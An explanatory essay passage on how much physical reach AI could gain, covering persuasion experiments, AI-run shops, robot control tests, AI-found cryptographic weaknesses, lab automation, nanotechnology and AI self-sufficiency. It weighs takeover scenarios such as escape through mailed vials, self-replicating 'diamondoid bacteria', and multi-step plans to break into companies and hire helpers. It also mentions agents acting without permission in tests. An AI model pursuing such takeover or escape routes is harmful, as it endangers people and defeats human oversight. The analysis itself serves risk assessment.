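Views about candidates in a real election were harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, where people had seen less advertising for the candidates, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

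Models can also be more persuasive than people who have a reason to try hard. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had participants take a quiz while a persuader urged them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed the model's advice about 68 per cent of the time and the humans' advice about 60 per cent.

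These are large effects for a few minutes of text, but they concern opinions and quiz answers. The participants had agreed to take part, and researchers paid them to talk to a program. Nobody asked them to risk their jobs, break the law or keep a secret from their families. A program that can change someone's mind about rail nationalisation may still fail to persuade them to unlock a laboratory.

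People have formed stronger attachments to AI outside the laboratory. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that tended to flatter people, from ChatGPT. Users protested so loudly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It remained in ChatGPT until February 2026. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* points out that GPT-4o had not been trying to build a large following, and asks what a clever AI could do if it tried.

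The revolt had a physical effect, because OpenAI kept computers running a model it had meant to switch off. It is also relevant to Lee's doubt that software could win co-conspirators who would help it in secret for months. Many users were loyal, some of them for months, which is more than Lee expected of people who could never meet their friend in person. But they campaigned in public for something they already wanted, and the model did not organise them. When OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, it said only about 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. ChatGPT had so many users that this was still a large number of people, but it isn't obvious how they could have helped build a weapon.

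Getting people to turn up somewhere once is easier. In June 2025, a group of AI agents in a public experiment called AI Village planned a storytelling event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. The agents needed a human volunteer to host it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* also mentions hundreds of people who gathered because of text from a language model, for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The people who ran the website that published the false listing unknowingly helped bring this about.

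### Money and hired help

An AI can get physical work done by paying people, even if they have no loyalty to it. To do this, it needs an account that nobody freezes, funds, and enough competence to give useful instructions and notice when someone is cheating it. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether AI agents were that competent.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a messaging service. It could not restock the fridge itself, so it emailed Andon Labs' staff, who did the work for an hourly fee. The physical side of the arrangement worked well.

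The agent lost money running the business, starting with $1,000 and ending with less than $800. When customers jokingly asked for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it bought a stock of them and sold them at a loss. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist. At one point it announced that it would make deliveries in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

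A later version with better models and stricter procedures made a profit in most weeks. But when the Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, journalists talked the agent into giving its goods away. The agent also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and lost more than $1,000 in about three weeks. Much of the successful persuasion in these shops was people persuading the agent to make decisions that lost money.

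In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a leased shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired some of them. The staff knew the shop was an experiment by a company that could pay them, so the experiment shows that people will work for a software manager when the employer behind it is legitimate, but not that they would work for software in hiding.

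A website called RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise physical errands for people to do, such as collecting a parcel. Thousands of people quickly signed up, but there was little work for them. A Wired reporter who offered himself for hire found mainly publicity stunts for AI companies and earned nothing.

The weakness in all these cases was the agent's judgement, which better models have already improved somewhat. Running a shop is also a harsh test in one respect, because the agent has to make a profit from customers who are trying to outwit it. An AI with stolen money could afford to overpay, but it would still depend on banks and suppliers, which can stop serving customers they find suspicious, and on people who might ask what the parcels were for.

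### Robots

A robot does not have to be persuaded or paid, but software needs access to one and the skill to control it. Until recently people wrote or trained specialised programs to control robots, but general language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now do it too. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee gave one such model, GPT-6 Astra, a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that by the fifth attempt the copy was surprisingly good.

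Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and light industrial tasks. The model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

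GPT-6.2 Astra got 40 of its 61 successes from four tasks that it completed on every attempt: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor, and walking to a goal. It succeeded in only 21 of its other 60 attempts. Every model walked to its goal every time, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack.

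Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones, because parts slip and distance estimates from cameras can be wrong. XDOF, a robotics company, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on two-armed robots, running each of 16 tasks 30 times. The model succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope. It also spread out a T-shirt, a task no model had completed in 143 earlier attempts.

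New software doubled the success rate on the same test in two months. That supports the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement that software holds robots back more than hardware does. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports similar progress across several tests. On five of them, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot software, also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

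Specialised systems have gone further in factories. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable model for turning sight and language into movement. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 worked on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, taking metal brackets from mixed bins and placing them in containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and they succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

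Google has not disclosed how many attempts that figure covers, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving. The figure also depends on what counted as a success. If the 96 per cent is for single brackets, a container that needs ten of them would come out right only about two times in three. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robot's maker, Apptronik, said that the model improved greatly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little of that improvement when it moved to the real line. A few weeks is quick for a factory, but it means that the same robot could not start work in a different plant immediately.

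The results are more mixed outside that one job. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the 200 or more tasks Google used to test the model. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, took a hanging cup down and set it on a table in 75 per cent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. The previous model never completed the toolbox or dustpan task.

All these robots did what their owners wanted. Someone who wanted to misuse one would have to break into it or trick the model that controls it. Google has tested whether its models can be tricked, using several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them and an older robotics model resisted 82 per cent. Argon is not, however, the model that moved Apollo's hands in the factory. An AI that got past such defences could use only the robots it could reach,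 and few capable robots exist at present.

### Large, lasting and unauthorised

Software without a body can affect the physical world. It has wrecked centrifuges, emptied petrol stations, hired shop staff and packed car parts. But nobody has recorded an AI causing a large, lasting physical effect against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

The attacks on infrastructure came closest in scale, but people planned them, and other people repaired the damage. The AI agents that targeted outsiders during tests acted without permission, but nobody has reported physical damage as a result. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path. Someone would also have to show that the harm could spread and that people would fail to stop it.

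An agent could conceivably break into a company, steal money and hire people to build something. There is now some evidence for each step, but the agent would have to succeed at all of them, so the chances multiply. If it had to get through five stages with an 80 per cent chance at each, it would finish about one time in three, and each failure would give somebody a reason to investigate. With a 96 per cent chance at each stage, it would finish about four times in five. Success would also be more likely if many copies could try at once, or if an agent could try again after a failure, as Mythos 5 did even after someone had publicly warned about its code.

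## What thinking can do without experiments and factories

An AI that breaks into a company or hires a shop assistant relies on things people have already made. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to invent, perhaps within days, new technology that would give it whatever physical reach it lacked. How quickly it could do this depends on how much of inventing is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments to finish and equipment to arrive.

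### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky made one of the boldest claims for pure thought in *That Alien Message*, a short story he published in May 2008. In the story, the average person would have an IQ of 140 on our scale. The stars begin to flicker about once a second, and over a month and a half the flickers spell out a picture of about 4 million bits (ones and zeros). A second picture comes ten years later, and a third ten years after that. With a decade to study each one, scientists work out much of the physics of the universe the pictures come from. The slow-witted beings who live there are running humanity's universe as a computer simulation. Humanity represents a superintelligent AI whose makers have no idea how much it understands.

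Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a serious candidate explanation by the third frame, though perhaps not the most likely one.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from evidence. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. So twenty bits could at best identify one theory among about a million equally likely ones. But an uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains about 7 million bits, so the limit still allows a great deal of deduction.

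In 2023 the computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that most of those bits would be useless. Once a viewer has seen that the apple speeds up steadily, further frames add very little. The amount of data doesn't show how much a viewer can learn from it, since even a superb camera produces plenty of data with its lens cap on.

A falling apple is also poor evidence for Newton's theory of gravity, in which all masses attract one another. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of

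$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

If only their gravity acted on them, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetical slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. On a webcam the apples would fall side by side with no visible attraction between them, which looks like evidence against Newton. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

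The essay included pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal later revealed were computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. Anyone who had confidently deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky said a superintelligence would think of relativity, and titotal showed that it could not tell from the apple whether relativity was true. A machine that has thought of the right theory still needs measurements that rule out the others. Yudkowsky also didn't think the software of the time supported his claim. In the thread *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a comment that is evidently his dismisses a program that had found laws in data as "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

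As titotal admits, no real AI would be so short of information. It could look up general relativity. The argument matters for questions nobody has answered yet, such as whether a new kind of machine would work.

At the end of the story, humanity escapes. People persuade the aliens to give them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers and work out how the aliens' equivalent of proteins fold. They then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better ones. All this takes three days for the aliens but half a billion years for the humans, who think about 60 billion times as fast. Even in the story, thinking alone is not enough, because the humans also depend on the aliens' experiments, laboratories and postal service.

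### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, mocked a similar plan in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. In the version he quotes, a superintelligence solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and has its first tiny machine two days later. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He calls the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

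Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything written about biology, because biologists have not yet collected the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cleverer scientist cannot make a cell grow faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A computer can run a simulation quickly, but someone has to check it against the real process, which the computer cannot speed up.

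Protein folding has since provided a good test of this view. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could often predict a protein's shape about as accurately as a laboratory could measure it, and far faster. Its predictions replaced many experiments, but it had learned to make them from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had spent half a century working out, mostly in laboratories.

Kelly's claim that thinkism doesn't work does not support his conclusion that readers can relax. He accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, and a dangerous invention would still be dangerous if it took three years instead of three days.

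### Marginal returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In three days, one copy could do at most 300 days' worth of thinking. Amodei thinks these copies would transform science, but that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and has limits.

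He borrows a concept from economics. The *marginal return* to something is how much people gain by adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force with spare planes gains a lot from another pilot, but one that has run out of planes gains almost nothing. Amodei suggests thinking about *marginal returns to intelligence* in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

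- the speed of the outside world, including how fast cells grow and people reply
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics, such as the speed of light.

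Amodei expects intelligent machines to get around many of these limits eventually. An AI that lacked data could help build a bigger particle accelerator, and one held up by animal experiments might learn to replace them with experiments on cells in a dish.

Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. One reason is that a few researchers make many of the most important discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters. Another is that people sometimes overlook uses for what they already know. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But he is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments cannot begin until others have finished.

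A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much such waiting matters. Suppose that a fraction *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world, and AI does everything else *s* times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + \dfrac{1-w}{s}}$$

If waiting takes up a fifth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, which is roughly what Amodei expects, waiting must take up less than a tenth of the time, and for a hundredfold speed-up, less than a hundredth. An AI could do better only by reducing the waiting, for example by running many experiments at once or inventing quicker ones.

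Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Most of the time in between went to testing and manufacturing.

A hostile AI would have fewer constraints than Amodei's list suggests, because he assumes a system that does not want to break laws or harm people. An AI designing a weapon, for example, would not need to prove that the weapon was safe. It would still have to find out whether the weapon worked, and it might have to do so without anyone noticing.

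Some readers think Amodei underestimates what intelligence can do. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, a commenter asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them. That is a fair question, but even if a way around exists, a machine might not be able to find and use it quickly. The answer probably differs by field.

### Mathematics and cryptography

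Mathematicians do not need laboratories, and a computer can often check their answers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) listed several open problems that AI had recently solved, including the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about polynomials.

Cryptography, the design and breaking of codes, is a branch of mathematics with immediate practical uses. Designers usually publish exactly how a code works, and its security depends on nobody finding a fast way to work out the secret key. A clever enough attacker may therefore need only the published description and a computer to break it.

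HAWK is a method of signing digital messages, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to attack it. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the number of steps needed to find a key from about 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery put no one's data at risk.

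The model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, a code that protects much of the world's data. The weakened form has only 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but still far too slow to use. The model's early replies were that the task was impossible, and a researcher had to prompt it to continue. It found the attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

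*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why some results take so long to check. Anyone can test the HAWK attack in a few hours by running it against a weaker version of the scheme, but people have to check the reasoning behind the AES attack because it can't be run. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert may still have to check that it proves the right thing. So even in mathematics, better thinking can leave people with a backlog of results to check.

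On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. They told the US government about them and are keeping their methods secret.

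This is the strongest evidence so far that thought alone can produce something dangerous. The models found weaknesses in a subject that generations of mathematicians had studied, and they did it without a laboratory or a factory. Fixing those weaknesses will take much longer than a calculation, because people have to replace software and equipment in an enormous number of places. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

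Breaking a code could also give an AI new ways to act on the world, since codes protect bank accounts and the computers that control machinery. But an attacker would still have to intercept the right messages or get access to the right computer. The companies have not disclosed which codes are weak or how much computing an attack would take, so outsiders cannot tell how much physical reach the discovery would give anyone.

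### Laboratory science

Scientists who work with cells or materials usually have to test their ideas in the physical world. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Many also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, which suggests AI is giving them ideas faster than they can test them.

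A backlog can grow without science slowing down. The scientists put most of the time they saved into more research, so they may be testing more ideas than before but thinking of new ones even faster. Their answers also depend on what they remember and how they define a backlog. But the answers fit Hall's report in Scientific American, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI has been less helpful at the laboratory bench. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that the tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

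A study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT helps to explain this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. Writing about an experiment faster doesn't make the experiment run faster. These two studies came from Google and OpenAI, which both sell AI and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks.

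Several groups have also tried letting AI direct the experiments. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub had a team of AI agents design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the covid virus. People made and tested them, and two bound better to recent variants of the virus. The agents could not predict which two would do so.

The same year, FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, announced that its AI system Robin had proposed using ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, to treat a common cause of blindness. The project took about two and a half months from first idea to finished paper. People did the laboratory work, and they tested the drug only on cells, so nobody yet knew whether it would help patients.

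In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed the experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, it had cut the cost of making one protein by 40 per cent. People still had to prepare and load the chemicals.

GPT-5 succeeded by running a huge number of experiments, most of them in parallel. Amodei expected this kind of speed-up. It worked well because each round was short. If each round had required mice to grow old, six rounds would have taken more than a decade. GPT-5 also needed a laboratory that already existed, and the company that owned it could switch it off.

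### Inventing and building

A correct design still has to be built, and building it can be most of the work. Lee used Szilard and the atomic bomb to show how much help an inventor needs, and the bomb is an example of this too. In March 1940, after a few weeks' thought, two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum of a few pages explaining how a bomb could work with a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The United States then spent years building enormous plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. The plants took more than four-fifths of the bomb project's budget, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

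The project also shows when calculation can replace a test. The physicists were so sure of the uranium bomb's simple design that they never tested a complete bomb before the attack on Hiroshima. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they exploded one in the New Mexico desert first. Their calculations for both bombs depended on years of laboratory measurements.

A superintelligence might need fewer people to design a weapon, but intelligence alone would not produce uranium plants. In Lee's article in Understanding AI, the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov explains that modern industry needs equipment from oil refineries to electron microscopes, and that every tool depends on "another layer of tools below" it. An inventor who needs something new may have to wait for several of these layers to be built. The wait would be much shorter for an invention that existing factories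 could make, or for one that could build itself.

### Nanotechnology as a shortcut

Self-replicating machines would let an AI avoid most of this waiting. People once feared that human engineers would release grey goo, but in many stories about superintelligence the AI invents the tiny machines itself. One of Bostrom's two takeover scenarios relies on self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology. Yudkowsky has described "diamondoid bacteria" that would copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, travel on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. He regards this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The AI would need outside help only with the first machines, because they would build the rest.

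Nobody knows whether machines that build products molecule by molecule are possible. The US National Research Council examined the idea at the request of Congress and concluded in 2006 that the speed, accuracy and efficiency such systems could reach "cannot be reliably predicted". The experts called for experiments and did not think more calculation would settle the question.

A small group of researchers, the Nanofactory Collaboration, had already started work on it. Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle led the group, which wanted to build a factory that might fit on a desk and turn simple chemicals such as natural gas into diamond-like products. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal tells the story of the project, which aimed to have commercial nanofactories working by 2030.

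The theorists designed a tiny tool to place two carbon atoms at a time on a diamond surface. At that scale a tool can't just let go of the atoms it carries, because it holds them by a chemical bond that has to be broken. The essay compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. In an early simulation, the best version of the tool deposited its atoms in only one of five attempts. Two such tools would also fuse if they met. A later paper claimed that the tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation.

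Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months of work on diamond, it had only a few blurry images of the surface. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place, and the team switched to silicon. The theorists had spent years improving a tool without discovering that nobody could see the surface clearly enough to use it. In 2023, Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used this kind of equipment to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

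An AI could not solve all such problems by calculation alone. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons, but they cannot solve them exactly for most materials. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons. To describe them fully on a coarse grid, with only 10 points in each of three directions, a computer would have to store 10<sup>3×28</sup>, or 10<sup>84</sup>, numbers. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations, and need experiments to find out how far to trust them. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, but nobody knows how good they could be.

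The chemist Richard Smalley raised a different objection in 2003, and *grey goo is unlikely* repeats it. He argued that a machine needs "something very much like an enzyme" to control how atoms react. If he was right, the first successful nanomachines may look more like living cells than tiny factories made of diamond. That would not make them safe, because living cells copy themselves very well.

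In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories of the kind Drexler imagined were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the forecast should depend on what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, rather than on the rate of human research. He thought they had about a 50 per cent chance of producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5 per cent chance of producing one made of diamond-like material.

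They disagreed mainly about experiments. In titotal's view, an AI that relied on people in laboratories would have to work at their pace, and an automated laboratory would take people years to build. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences with a whole country's people to help them could build one in a year or two. Both admitted they were guessing. Kokotajlo's estimate also assumes a great deal, because an AI that a whole country obeyed would already have enormous physical reach.

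### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposed a way to improve on such guesses. It quotes Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But people have put far less effort into working out how hard the resulting inventions would be to build. Epoch AI suggests that researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, state their assumptions about the AI (including its numbers, speed and access to equipment) and estimate how long the work would take.

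People have sometimes made good estimates of this kind. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out on paper that a rocket could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation for the speed a rocket can gain is

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here *v<sub>e</sub>* is the speed of the exhaust, *m<sub>0</sub>* is the rocket's weight at launch and *m<sub>1</sub>* is its weight once it has burned its fuel. Staying in a low orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometres per second. If we ignore gravity and air resistance, a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen would have to weigh about six times as much at launch as in orbit, and one burning gunpowder about 22,000 times as much.

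Tsiolkovsky could get this far without a workshop because the answer depends on only a few quantities. His equation did not show how to build an engine that would not explode, and learning that took decades of trials. Drexler's calculations about tiny machines are a similar attempt to show what is physically possible, but they involve many more things that could go wrong. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples, and that including failures might make this kind of forecasting look much worse.

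Even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI argues, researchers can start by considering a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still succeed, but their failure would at least show which extra ability it needed.

Epoch AI could think of only one public study of this kind, Damon Binder's work on how fast robots could build solar power. It knew of none on nanotechnology, which many takeover stories depend on.

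## Whether AI could carry on without people

An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines could take over the jobs that people do for it. Its computers would need constant electricity, and people deliver the fuel, repair the power lines and staff the control rooms. Some dams and solar farms might run unattended for a while, but nobody would fix them when they broke. The AI's chips and cooling equipment would wear out too, and making new chips takes mines, chemical plants and some of the most complicated factories in the world.

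This dependence gives people some protection, because an AI that planned years ahead would have a reason to keep its workers alive until it could replace them. It would not stop an AI that miscalculated or did not care whether it survived.

### Self-sufficient AI

Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would need people until they had reproductive organs of their own. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) updates this point by calling a population of AI systems *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips, power stations, factories and robots that the population would need.

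An AI could have the skills to carry on without people and still not be self-sufficient. It might be clever enough to run a power station, but that would not help it if people were still running all the power stations when humanity died out. Cotra expects companies to automate such work soon after AI can do it, because they could then produce more at lower cost.

Making copies might be easy at first, since the AI could write more efficient versions of itself that fit on the same computers. To keep growing, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. It would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, and survive solar storms and the pollution from its own industry.

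Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. When Cotra and Lee debated the question in 2026, Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty years. His median forecast was fifty years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Lee expects that even after someone builds a robot that can do everything a person can, producing 100 million or a billion affordable ones will take 10 to 20 years. He has seen promising machines spread slowly before. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need too much looking after for the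 profit they make.

Lunch deliveries are a doubtful guide, though, because they are worth so little. A machine that could do almost any manual job would attract far more investment. In her forecast, Cotra assumes that companies will automate physical and mental work at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines instead.

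### Hands and touch

Lee thinks today's humanoid robots lack good enough bodies, while Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough minds. If Cotra is right, a software update could make every existing robot more useful at once, whereas if Lee is right, engineers will have to design new bodies and factories will have to build them.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well the way they are now trained. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to a Fortune (2025) article about his views. Brooks points out that companies train humanoids largely on videos of people at work, which record nothing about touch or force, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most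 robots still grip things between two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks has a stake in the matter because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who prefer humanoids, but he has also spent decades building humanoids himself.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the obstacle. He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have since used such machines for surgery and undersea construction. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Binder concludes that a capable mind can do a lot with crude hands. The split hook is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people who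 use one have another hand that can feel.

The XDOF tests, in which new software alone made robots much more successful, support Cotra and Binder. Brooks's objection also applies mainly to jobs designed for human hands. Binder expects people to redesign the work, for example by fixing a tool to a robot's arm instead of giving the robot fingers to hold it. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. Clumsy hands would therefore delay self-sufficiency and make it more expensive, but probably would not prevent it.

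### Wear and repair

Durability may be a harder problem than clumsiness. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working round the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Lee's robot would do only about $5,000 worth of work before it broke down, so nobody would buy it unless repairs were very cheap.

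Durability also limits how many robots can be at work at once. In the long run, the total equals the number built each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. Factories that made 500,000 robots a year could sustain 2.5 million if each lasted five years, but fewer than 10,000 if each lasted a week. Without people, robots would also have to make the spare parts and repair one another.

Lee thinks companies will often choose simpler machines over humanoid robots. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher, and can do perhaps 90 per cent of a job as long as a person brings it the box of parts. Automation could therefore advance for a long time while people remain essential. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate a steady yearly doubling of robots with bodies as good as ours. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once such a trend begins, but thought nobody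 could say when the robots would become reliable enough.

### What factory workers know

Lee's next example is computer chip factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that killed those workers would have to learn their trade before its own chips wore out.

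Cotra gives two reasons to think an AI could avoid this. Companies might already have trained AI systems to do the workers' jobs, since chip production is holding back the whole AI industry and expanding it would be very profitable. Or the systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

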